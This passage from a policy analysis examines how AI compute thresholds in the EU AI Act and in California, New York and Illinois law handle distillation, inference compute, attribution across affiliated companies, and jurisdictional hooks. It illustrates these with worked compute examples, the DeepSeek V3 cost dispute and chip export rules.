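In distillation, the student can learn from text the teacher generated or from soft labels, the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Soft labels carry more information per example because they include the probabilities of tokens the teacher did not output. Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained systems demonstrate a task to a new one, which can surpass them. Reincarnation is the more general use of earlier systems to speed up the training of a new one.

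They estimate that reuse can cut training compute by up to about ten times. The evidence for language models is mixed:

- The best distilled models in one set of experiments matched undistilled models with 60% less compute, a saving of 2.5 times.
- Orca, a student of OpenAI's models, took about a tenth of the compute of ChatGPT.
- MiniMA used 50 times less compute than its teacher, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

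Only the first of these compares models of equal performance. A student a tenth the size of its teacher does not show a tenfold compute saving if it is also less capable. The better evidence for a tenfold saving comes from kickstarting, where a student needed about 9.6 times fewer steps to match a system trained from scratch, and from reincarnation, where the saving was 10 to 15 times for matching an earlier system but only 2 to 5 times for surpassing it. A tenfold saving is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical saving for language models.

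Distillation is also ordinary commercial practice. Epoch AI notes that Meta trained two of its Llama 4 models with help from a larger one, Behemoth, mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta had announced Behemoth but not released it when the smaller models came out. Using an unreleased teacher model is therefore weak evidence that a developer is trying to avoid a threshold.

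The text of the EU Act does not address reuse, but the Commission's guidelines now do. They exclude the computation used to train a teacher model and count only the computation the teacher uses to generate private data. The Commission apparently changed its mind, since Casper and colleagues described its earlier draft as counting teacher models. The American definitions do not mention teachers. A student is a new model with new parameters, so the teacher's training is hard to describe as either the student's original training run or a later modification of the student.

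### DeepSeek-V3 and the $6 million figure

The best-known dispute over what a training total leaves out is about the cost of DeepSeek's V3 model. After the Chinese company released V3 in December 2024, people widely quoted a training cost of about $6 million, far below what American companies were thought to spend. Casper and colleagues object that V3 was partly distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, whose training the $6 million excluded. Anyone who took that figure as the cost of the whole project would have badly underestimated it.

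DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the cost of renting chips for V3's official training run, not earlier research and experiments. Much of the confusion arose when others repeated the number without that qualification. A regulator that asks for one total, without a list of what it covers, could also mistake a partial figure for a complete one.

Counting the teacher model's compute would probably not have changed V3's legal position. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining. If its teacher had used the same amount, plus a fifth more for reinforcement learning, the total would be about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold of 10^25.

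DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's pretrained parameters and used an R1 model in V3's later training, so adding R1's full total to V3's could count the same pretraining twice. A rule that includes teacher models should count every operation in a model's ancestry, but only once.

### Counting an unreleased teacher

Suppose a European company trains a teacher with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and never releases it. It uses another 0.5 × 10^24 to generate private answers from the teacher, then trains a student on them with 3 × 10^24. Whether the student crosses the threshold depends on whether the rule counts the compute used to train the teacher.

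| Rule | Student's total | Line | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission: leave out the teacher's training | 3.5 × 10^24 | 10^25 | No |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, first remedy: cover a student if its teacher is above the line | 3.5 × 10^24 (teacher 8 × 10^24) | 10^25 | No |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, second remedy: lower the line tenfold for reused models | 3.5 × 10^24 | 10^24 | Yes |
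| Casper and colleagues: include the teacher's training | 1.15 × 10^25 | 10^25 | Yes |

The first remedy fails here because the teacher is below the threshold. That remedy is meant for a larger, unreleased teacher, which Pistillo and Villalobos call "incognito". Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company could use such a teacher under the EU Act by training it above 10^25 FLOP, never marketing it in the EU, and selling only a student that is nearly as capable. Harned adds that this may not work, because the Act can also classify a model by its capabilities.

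The Commission's guidelines might also bring the teacher model under the Act. They treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product it supplies to others, and producing a commercial student model might qualify. The teacher's training would still not count toward the student's total.

The second remedy covers the student model but is too blunt. Many models learn something from another model's outputs, so a tenfold reduction would apply equally to a developer that used a teacher for 1% of its data and one that used it for all of its data. Adding the teacher's actual compute at least bases the result on what the company did.

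### One teacher with many students

If a company uses one teacher to train ten students like the one above, and each student's total includes all of the teacher's training compute, the ten totals add up to 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP, although the company used only 4.3 × 10^25. This looks like double counting, and an accountant would divide that compute among the students.

Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would make the rule easy to avoid. With two students, each would be assigned 4 × 10^24 of the teacher's compute, for a total of 7.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The company could therefore exempt its main product by releasing an unneeded second student, even though the first would be exactly as capable as before.

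The same operations can be counted toward several models without harm, because the regulator never adds different models' totals together. The threshold concerns the computation behind each model, and each student benefited from all of the teacher's training. Research shared among models is different, because it is often unclear which models benefited from it.

The stronger objection to full counting is that it would cover very weak students. If a teacher took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, even a student small enough to run on a phone would exceed the European threshold. If reuse cuts the compute needed by at most about ten times, as Pistillo and Villalobos estimate, a student trained with less than a tenth of the threshold is unlikely to match a model trained at the threshold. A rule could therefore count the teacher's compute in full, but only for students whose own training exceeds 10^24 FLOP in Europe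 or 10^25 operations in the United States. This would cover the student in the earlier example but not the one on the phone. The regulator would need to revisit the tenfold figure as distillation improves.

The rule would also need a minimum for the teacher's contribution, such as a share of the student's training tokens, so that a few borrowed examples would not add a large teacher's entire training compute to the student's total. Erben and colleagues would instead test whether the data is reusable, and would count the compute used to produce soft labels because it is specific to one student. That boundary is not clear-cut, since a developer can store a teacher's soft labels for a fixed set of text and train several students on them.

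A developer might publish its teacher model so that it counts as a free public resource. Casper and colleagues would generally exempt openly available models, but suggest that regulators still count anything the developer released in, say, the six months before the new project began.

### Moving computation from training to use

A developer can improve a trained model's answers by using more compute to run it (inference), either letting it reason for longer or generating many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can cut the training compute needed for the same performance by about 99%. The benefit then levels off, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

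*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that thresholds would weaken as companies turned to this kind of reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds that none yet attaches a duty to inference.

The proposed remedy is to convert unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. In Pistillo and Villalobos's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP for inference. If the developer raises this to 10^15, the paper counts the training compute as 10^26 FLOP, two orders of magnitude higher. The paper describes the increase in inference compute as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.

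The unit is a more serious problem. The paper says it measures inference per request, but 10^11 FLOP is roughly what a model of that size needs to produce a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10^14 FLOP. Applied literally, the remedy would multiply the training compute of nearly every language model by a hundred.

Even with the right unit, the total would depend on how people used the model. One customer might ask for a single answer and another for 10,000 attempts at the same problem, and a developer that publishes its model's parameters cannot see or limit this use. The paper also acknowledges that heavy inference may be a poor way to avoid a threshold, because the developer saves on training once but pays more for every request. The added expense is a real deterrent for a product with millions of users, but a weak one for a few valuable tasks, such as searching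 for software vulnerabilities.

Several models can also work together without sharing any parameters. Harned describes researchers who passed answers among six openly available models and beat GPT-4o on one benchmark, although each model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A regulator would learn little from adding up the training compute of all six, because anyone can assemble such a group in an afternoon and replace any of the models in it.

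Testing is therefore more useful than adding inference compute to the training total. A regulator can give a model below the threshold as much inference as a determined customer could afford, and the same tools, and see what it can do. The European Commission could then use the results to designate the model, an option the three state laws do not offer.

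## Attributing compute when several companies take part

A model's compute total has little legal effect until the law makes someone responsible for it. Assigning that responsibility is harder when a parent company pretrains the model, a subsidiary continues the training, a contractor runs some of the jobs and a cloud company owns the chips. If a law counts each company's compute separately, a group can train a model above the threshold while every member stays below it. Whether this works depends on how the law defines the developer.

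### Who counts as the developer

The EU Act places its duties on the provider, a term that covers anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark" (quoted in European Commission, 2025). A company therefore cannot avoid these duties by paying another company to do the training. If company B develops a model on behalf of company A, and A markets it, A is the provider. If a consortium has several organisations develop its model, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

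California's SB 53 defines developers by training rather than sale. In the text held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)), a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or initiated its training, and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires.

New York copies this definition. Illinois covers a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and the enacted law still does not mention computing power the person only intends to use. Both states also define "person", which SB 53's list of definitions does not. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, "person" includes a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". The Illinois General Assembly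 adopted the same phrase.

| Law | Who owes the duties | Whose compute counts | What affiliates add |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name | Everyone's, if it produced the model's parameters | No separate rule |
| California | A person who trained the model or initiated its training | That person's own | Revenue only |
| New York | The same, but a group acting in concert can be one person | The whole group's | Revenue only |
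| Illinois | Much the same as New York | The whole group's | Revenue only |

### Affiliates count toward revenue but not compute

All three states count affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is large, but none of their definitions counts affiliates' compute. Under California's law, two sister companies that each put 6 × 10^25 operations into the same model would have a good argument that neither is a frontier developer, even though the model, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, is a frontier model.

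One way California could answer this argument is to say that a parent "used" the computing power of a subsidiary whose work it directed, as an employer uses the work of its staff. This would be convincing if the parent planned the whole project and the subsidiary only carried out its part. The companies would reply that the legislature knew how to combine affiliates, since it did so for revenue, and chose not to for compute.

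The other, weaker answer is that a company continuing another's work takes on the compute of the original training run. The state could argue this because the definition of a frontier model counts that run as well as later modifications. But then a student who briefly fine-tuned an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer, which the condition that the person must have used the computing power seems designed to prevent.

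No court appears to have decided the question. A short amendment to SB 53 would settle it by counting computing power that the developer "or its affiliates" used on the same model.

### Joint ventures, contractors and cloud companies

A joint venture that does all the training itself has used all the compute, so dividing its ownership does not lower the count. The venture may still escape SB 53's heavier duties for large developers, because the law does not define control. If two rich companies each own half of a new company with no revenue, each could say that it does not control the venture, which would make the venture a frontier developer but not a large one. New York and Illinois could instead treat the owners and the venture as a group acting in concert and add up their revenue. Both states require large developers to disclose their main owners, but a venture that considers itself small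 would not make this disclosure.

In the United States, both the contractor and the client can be legally responsible for a contracted training run. A contractor that performs a whole run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations has trained the model and used the compute. Its client initiated the training, and arguably used the compute by paying for it. If the client instead hires two contractors for 6 × 10^25 operations each, the argument for holding the client responsible matters much more, because neither contractor is above the threshold.

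The Commission avoids this difficulty by treating work done on the provider's behalf as part of the provider's own model. When it is unclear who modified a model, the Commission suggests in its guidelines looking at who controls the parameters. For example, a customer that fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service usually doesn't hold the parameters.

A cloud company's chips perform the operations, but on the natural reading of the state laws, the customer is the one using them to train a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads New York's law as excluding companies that only host, license, deploy or build on other developers' models. This seems right for a company that only rents out chips. A cloud company that also supplies training data and engineers in return for a share in the model is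 closer to a partner.

### Three companies and one model

Suppose a parent company pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and passes it privately to an affiliate. The affiliate trains it further, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^26. A third company, with no ownership ties to the others, sells the finished model under its own name. The parent and affiliate have combined revenue above $500 million, and all four laws are in force and apply to the companies' activities.

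In Europe the split achieves nothing, since the total is 12 times the threshold and the parent's share alone is six times. The only uncertainty is who must comply, and that depends on the arrangement with the seller:

- If the seller ordered the model, the seller is the provider.
- If the group built the model on its own initiative and supplied it to the seller in the EU, the company that supplied it is the provider. Here that is probably the affiliate.
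- If the group supplied it outside the EU and clearly ruled out European use, but the seller built it into a product and sold that in the EU anyway, the seller is the provider.

The company that is the provider must meet all the systemic-risk duties. A company that orders a model to sell should obtain the planned compute figure when it signs the contract, because the Commission expects an estimate before training starts.

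Under a literal reading of California's law, no company has any duties, because the parent and the affiliate each used 6 × 10^25 operations and the seller used none. If a court attributed the affiliate's compute to the parent, the parent would be a large frontier developer with the full set of duties.

SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to publish a report when it deploys a new model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is further development. Passing the half-trained model to the affiliate would not count as deployment. The affiliate's delivery to the seller probably would, but if only the parent were a frontier developer, the parent could argue that it had not deployed the model.

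In New York and Illinois, the parent and the affiliate are very likely a group acting in concert. The group used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one.

| Law | Parent | Affiliate | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Nothing, unless it supplied the finished model | All systemic-risk duties, if it supplied the finished model in the EU | All systemic-risk duties, if it ordered the model or sold it in the EU against the group's terms |
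| California | Nothing on a literal reading; a large developer's duties if the affiliate's compute counts as its own | Nothing on a literal reading | Nothing |
| New York | With the affiliate: framework, public report, incident reports within 72 hours, disclosure statement | Shared with the parent | Nothing, if it only resells |
| Illinois | With the affiliate: public report, incident reports within 72 hours and disclosure statement from 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Shared with the parent | Nothing, if it only resells |

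The definitions in New York and Illinois do not specify which member of a group must file the documents. A drafter could make every member responsible but let one filing satisfy the duty for all. The seller might also belong to the group if it had ordered the model and helped plan its training.

The result changes if the two training companies are unrelated. Suppose the first sells its model, and a year later the buyer decides to double the compute. They did not act in concert, and neither used 10^26 operations, so probably neither is a frontier developer in any of the three states. In Europe, the one-third rule for modifiers, which Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also describes, would normally make the buyer a provider.

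### Formal partners and open models

Casper and colleagues propose treating several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. The parent and the affiliate would then have a combined total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and no court would need to decide how to divide the compute between them. The proposal would also cover two unrelated companies with a contract to build a model together, which a rule about affiliates would miss.

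The paper proposes counting computation that the developer pays for or obtains through its partners, but exempting free, open resources. One reason is that the records behind open models and datasets are often unreliable. The other is that anyone can already use these resources, so they set a minimum level of ability that everyone can easily reach.

This exemption would create a loophole, because the parent could publish its pretrained model and the affiliate could then download it and report only its own 6 × 10^25 operations. The paper therefore suggests counting a resource that the developer released shortly before it began developing the new model, for example within six months. Because formal partners count as one developer, this rule would apply to a model that either of them had released.

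A group could still wait seven months. At the pace of algorithmic progress given earlier, equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, training done seven months ago is only as effective as training with about 58% of that compute today. The group would also have given its base model to every competitor. Few leading developers would accept that to avoid a safety framework, but a company that had planned to publish the model anyway would lose much less.

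It would be simpler to count a developer's own open releases without a time limit. A company that did the training itself has little excuse for unreliable records. SB 53 seems to count this way already, because a developer that trained both stages has used all of the compute, whether or not it published the model in between. A permanent rule would treat a developer building on its own old model more strictly than a rival building on the same download, but only the developer controls when the model is released.

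### What a formal-partner rule misses

Two start-ups with the same investor might agree informally that one will publish a base model and the other will finish it. The partnership rule would not cover them, and neither would the six-month exception, since the second company did not release the model. The New York and Illinois laws could apply to them as a group acting in concert, if the state could prove the arrangement. An investigator could look for signs that the second company was not an ordinary downloader, such as chips reserved before the release or files that the first company never published, including its training data or the saved settings needed to resume the run.

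Casper and colleagues would count purchased model outputs toward the buyer's training compute and let the buyer estimate the amount from market prices. But the price of an output mostly reflects the cost of generating it, so the estimate captures little of the compute used to train the model that produced it. If a company buys $1 million of outputs, the purchase counts as about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, based on Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26. The model that produced the outputs may have taken a hundred times as much to train. Casper and colleagues' separate threshold for development costs would not help, because the buyer spent only $1 million. According to the National Law Review, the earlier definition of a frontier model in New York's RAISE Act expressly included distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs, but the amended definition does not.

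The exemption also covers a genuine third party that builds on open parameters. If a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 4 × 10^25 of its own, the total is 1.3 × 10^26, but Casper and colleagues would count only the 4 × 10^25. The company is not evading the threshold and may have had no contact with the original developer. Its model is still as capable as one that a single company trained in the same way, and the freely available version lacks the abilities that the later training added. The European test handles this better, since it exempts small modifications and covers large ones. Casper and colleagues leave open what to do when the downloaded model is already above the threshold.

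### Choosing a rule that honest partners can follow

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a person can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

A control test does well on all of these. Companies know who owns them, and outsiders can often check. The burden is small because the test would combine only compute that affiliates used on the same model. Its main weakness is that it does not cover independent partners and may not cover equal joint ventures.

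A common-purpose test like those in New York and Illinois covers these partners, but it is harder to apply in advance and can burden universities. If 40 universities each contributed 3 × 10^24 operations to one open model, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. Together they could count as a single frontier developer, and their combined revenue could make them a large one. New York exempts accredited colleges in the state when they are doing academic research, along with the Empire AI research consortium. It does not extend this exemption to universities elsewhere, and the laws of California and Illinois do not appear to contain a similar one.

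The definitions of "person" in New York and Illinois refer to "any other nongovernmental organization", so they may not cover public universities and government laboratories. If they don't, a company that shares a training run with a public laboratory could argue that the laboratory's compute does not count toward the threshold. The EU definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities.

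A drafter can protect small contributors by counting every member's operations but placing the duties on the coordinator, as the Commission usually does, and requiring only records from the others. Exempting small contributions from the count would be a mistake, because a company could then divide one large run among many small partners.

A duty to pass on compute figures would help even if the companies were unrelated. Anyone who supplied a trained model for further training would have to state its cumulative compute, in the contract or alongside an open release, and the recipient would add the compute it used. The supplier already needs this figure for its own compliance, and a university could estimate it from the model's size and training data. The Commission's guidelines already give companies that modify models a reason to ask for it. A company modifying the model in the three-company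 example could add 4 × 10^25 operations before reaching the one-third mark if it knew the original figure, but only about 3.3 × 10^24 if it neither knew the figure nor could estimate it.

This duty to pass on a compute figure does not determine which company is responsible, so it can only supplement the other tests. The recipient may also be unable to check the figure, so the law should protect a recipient that reasonably relied on a false one and hold the supplier responsible, unless the two are affiliates or planned the training together.

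## Choosing what ties a developer to the jurisdiction

After deciding whose compute counts, a drafter has to choose the jurisdictional hook, which ties a developer to the law. A developer can escape a hook by moving whatever the hook depends on. With the best hooks, escaping costs a developer more than complying, and the regulator can still reach someone if the developer escapes anyway.

### Five possible hooks

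| Hook | Move that defeats it | Cost of the move | Who is still within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of training | Running the job in a foreign data centre | Low | The developer, if it has local offices or sales |
| Location of the chips | Renting chips abroad | Low | Local data-centre operators, for other jobs |
| Seat of the developer | Moving the headquarters, or giving the project to a foreign company | Low on paper, high if staff and owners must move | Local staff, offices and customers |
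| Place of sale or use | Leaving the market | The profit from that market | Local companies that bring the model in |
| Nationality of the chips' supplier | Buying chips from another country | High while the alternatives are slower or scarcer | The supplier, which controls future shipments |

Training is easy to move because its inputs and outputs are small. A training set of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes as plain text, which fits on a few hard drives, and a finished model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes. The engineers can stay where they are and direct the work remotely. The chips and the developer would then be in different jurisdictions, so a drafter who writes "trained in this state" should specify which location counts.

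The main cost of moving training abroad is any higher price for computing there. By the earlier estimates, the duties cost about 15% of the compute bill at the European threshold and 2% at the American ones. If the EU regulated only models trained in Europe, a developer near 10^25 FLOP would save money by moving whenever computing abroad cost less than about 15% more.

Leaving a market costs a company far more if it earns money there. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. If a developer made $100 million a year in profit from American customers, spread in that proportion, leaving those states would mean giving up $40 million a year to avoid duties that probably cost a few million at most. But a developer that gives its model away may earn almost nothing there, and could then escape a law based on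 where models are offered nearly as easily as one based on where they are trained.

### The hooks in the four laws

The EU Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based or trained the model. A provider outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative there by written mandate. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, answers the Commission's requests, and must end the mandate if the provider breaks the rules. Open-source providers need no representative unless their model poses systemic risk.

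Because the Act's coverage depends on where a model is marketed, it appears not to cover a model that a company trains in Paris and sells only in Asia.

SB 53 has no territorial clause. In AGORA's copy of the text, it covers any person who has trained a frontier model or initiated its training. Read literally, that includes a company in Singapore with no Californian customers, although courts would probably not apply it so widely.

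New York's legislature limited its law to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to the New York State Senate's text. A separate rule forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. Because "in part" is enough, a company that sells nothing in New York could be covered if some of its engineers develop the model in Manhattan.

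Illinois ties developers to the state in almost the same way. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, developers covered in California or New York will almost certainly be covered in Illinois too if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in the state. Clark Hill's *Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Creates New Compliance Obligations* (2026) notes that the law can cover developers based elsewhere.

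The table applies these hooks to a model above 10^26 operations.

| Situation | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in Texas, sold everywhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained in Texas, sold only in Texas, some engineers in New York | No | Yes, read literally | Yes | No |
| Trained and used only inside the company, all in New York | Usually no | Yes, read literally | Yes | No |
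| Trained and sold only in Asia | No | Yes, read literally | No | No |

Kumar and Manning likewise assume that neither the EU nor the US would regulate a model trained and offered only in other countries, such as China.

In practice a developer can hardly sell to Americans and avoid all three states. It would have to turn away individual customers who live in Chicago or New York, as well as national companies with an office in either place. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three states' laws a de facto national standard, because developers will deploy their advanced models nationwide.

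### Models whose makers exclude Europe

A developer might sell its model only in the United States, to a company that builds it into a product and sells the product in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer is then normally the provider, even if it said nothing about Europe, because its model has reached the EU market inside the product.

The developer does not count as the model's provider if it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including use in products meant for the EU. The company that brings the model into the EU becomes the provider instead. The Commission can then deal with a company that has European customers, but often that company did not train the model and has no training records. The company can estimate the training compute if the developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, but it can do much less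 about the security of parameters held by somebody else. Most companies in that position would probably choose another model, which would keep the unassessed one out of European products.

A licence clause is easy to write, so the Commission should also check whether the developer enforces it. Relevant signs are whether the developer blocks European accounts, refuses European payments and acts when it learns of a breach.

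Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models shows how an exclusion can fall short. It denies people living in the EU and companies based there any rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. But this restriction does not apply to people who merely use a product containing the models, so an American company could build such a product and offer it to Europeans without breaking the licence. That is hard to call a clear exclusion of European use under the guidelines, so Meta might still be the provider. Even then, the systemic-risk duties would not apply automatically, because the two Llama 4 models Meta released appear to have been trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

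The guidelines work less well for open models that people download directly. If a developer excludes Europe and a European runs the model on a home computer, no company has sold anything, and nobody is obviously the provider.

### Withheld and delayed releases

Companies have often released AI products late in Europe, or not at all, and have usually explained why.

| Product | What happened | Main reason given |
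|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 | An order from the Italian data-protection authority |
| Google's Bard | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide release | Discussions with privacy regulators |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |
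| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Withheld from EU developers since 2024 | "The unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" |

No company in the table blamed a compute threshold. Meta gave its statement to Axios in July 2024, and Axios reported that Meta was concerned about data-protection law and its effect on training with Europeans' data, not about the AI Act.

Meta's other releases support that account. In the same month, it released Llama 3.1 405B, a text model, in Europe as well as elsewhere. Meta put that model's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the European threshold. The larger of the multimodal models it withheld two months later was built on a text model with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP before the image training. Meta therefore released a model above the threshold in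 Europe and withheld one that was probably below it. This is only modest evidence about the threshold, because the systemic-risk duties did not yet apply in 2024.

The three companies that were selling a service or a phone came back within months, while Meta, which gives its models away, kept the restriction. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the cost of leaving depends on what a company earns in the market. But four cases chosen because they are well known cannot establish the pattern.

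A company's stated reasons for delaying a product also call for some caution. Blaming regulation puts pressure on legislators, and the delay gives the company time to translate the product or find enough chips. A regulator could test the explanation by checking whether the company also held the product back from countries without the rule.

### Models used only inside the company

A model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. Its developer may use it to write software or conduct research, and the model may escape the developer's control or somebody may steal it. If the law applies only to models on the market, a company can avoid it by training a model abroad and keeping it to itself.

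The European rule covers part of this gap. The guidelines cover internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, and internal use that affects the rights of people in the EU. They would cover a bank that used its own model to decide on Europeans' loans. They probably would not cover a laboratory in California that used a model only to design its next one, until the laboratory marketed something that depended on the internal model. Even then, the laboratory could argue that the internal model was useful but not essential.

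The American laws deal with internal use directly. Large developers must normally send California a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months. New York has the same rule, and so does Illinois, according to Clark Hill. But the public report on each new model is due only when the model is deployed, so a company can postpone it indefinitely by keeping the model in-house.

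New York's territorial limit reopens the gap for some companies because it applies model by model. Suppose a large developer sells one frontier model in New York and trains another in Texas for its own researchers, none of whom work in New York. The law covers the model on sale but not the internal one, which may well be more capable. California's law applies to the developer, so the quarterly summaries should cover both models.

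A drafter could combine these approaches by covering any developer that sells, trains or runs a frontier model locally, and then applying the internal-use duties to all of that developer's frontier models, wherever they are. To escape the duties, the company would have to give up the whole market, because withholding only its best model would not be enough. The rule would not help with a foreign company that sells nothing locally, and a domestic law can do little about such a company beyond drawing on information from other governments.

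### How training moved when chip rules made it worthwhile

Chinese developers provide the best evidence of how easily developers can move training abroad. After the 2022 chip export rule, some of them trained on restricted chips in other countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from one Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained a model on about 300 rented servers. The company had rented servers through a Singaporean subsidiary and later through a company registered in Malaysia. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres.

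If each of the 300 servers held eight H100 chips, a common arrangement, the cluster could have performed 10^25 operations in about 14 weeks at 50% utilisation. A developer could therefore move a training run of that size with some flights and a rental contract.

American officials responded by extending the 2022 rule, which had depended mainly on where the chips went. From November 2023, a licence was also required if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that this applies to such companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. A Chinese group could therefore no longer lawfully avoid the licence requirement by buying chips through a Malaysian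 shell company.

The group could still rent them from somebody else. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 deals with renting, and BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, describes its aim as stopping companies from circumventing the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

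- Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China or another embargoed country.
- Computing is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, the same measure as in the 2022 chip rule.
- Data centres count together if their operator has linked them to share work as a unified whole.
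- A data centre that switches its existing chips to such customers can also need a licence.
- Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

The rule separately requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users.

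An H100 scores about 15,800 units, so 12 million units equals roughly 760 H100s. On the assumption above, the cluster in Malaysia would have been about three times the limit. At 50% utilisation, 760 chips would need about 10 months to reach 10^25 operations and more than eight years to reach 10^26. The export rule therefore restricts access to computing at a much smaller scale than any of the safety laws do.

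The provision on linked data centres is also a useful model for rules against structuring. A Chinese developer could rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites and stay below the limit at every one. To use all 7,000 chips in a single ordinary training run, it would need to connect the sites, which would then probably count together. The provision is harder to apply to training methods that let distant sites work almost independently and exchange results only occasionally.

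For chips already abroad, the US government relies largely on its control of future supply. It may be unable to fine a data centre in Malaysia, but it can make that data centre's next shipment harder to obtain. Enforcement over past shipments has been more lenient. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement*, under the May guidance data centres did not, until further notice, have to stop using chips that they may have received without a valid licence.

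### Why this says little about escaping safety duties

An export control denies a company the chips, so a Chinese developer that stays at home may have to train on slower hardware or train a smaller model. Going abroad can therefore be worth as much as the improvement in the model. A safety law does not limit the chips a developer can use, but requires it to test, report on and secure its models. Near 10^26 operations, avoiding that work saves perhaps a million or two in staff time and evaluation, plus the costs of security and delay, which are harder to estimate.

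The incentive to move also differs. Chinese developers moved to where the chips were and kept their customers. Under a market hook, a developer that moves its training to Malaysia but still sells in Europe gains nothing, because its duties stay the same.

The Chinese cases show that moving a training run is cheap and technically easy, but not that developers would do it to avoid a safety framework. They are still strong evidence against tying a developer to the jurisdiction only by where it trains or where the chips are, since even a small saving could then justify moving the run.

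A safety regulator would also struggle to copy the American practice of basing jurisdiction on the supplier. It works because Nvidia and the other leading chip designers are American and their products are hard to replace. Neither California nor the EU has that control over the chips. A federal safety law could make a licence conditional on the user's compliance, but that would give customers another reason, on top of the export controls, to buy from China.

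### Reaching companies with nothing in the country

A law can cover a foreign developer without giving the regulator any way to collect a fine. Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, is an example. The French, Italian and Greek data-protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022. The company had no European office and denied that European law applied to it. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied, and the Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines, so a European regulator cannot easily collect from such a company in the United States.

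The authorised representative is more useful for communicating with a provider than for collecting fines from it. The Commission can send requests to the representative, but the Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider. If drafters expect some sellers to have no local assets, they could require a financial guarantee before the first sale, though this would burden small developers most.

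Regulators can also act through local companies. In June 2025, after DeepSeek failed to bring its app into line with European data-protection law, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Regulators could similarly act against an AI model through cloud platforms, payment companies or business customers. This would work better for a paid service than for parameters that people have already copied.

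### When two governments disagree

Many apparent conflicts between laws are only differences in strictness. For example, California and New York set different deadlines for reporting incidents, but a developer covered by both can comply with both by meeting the shorter one.

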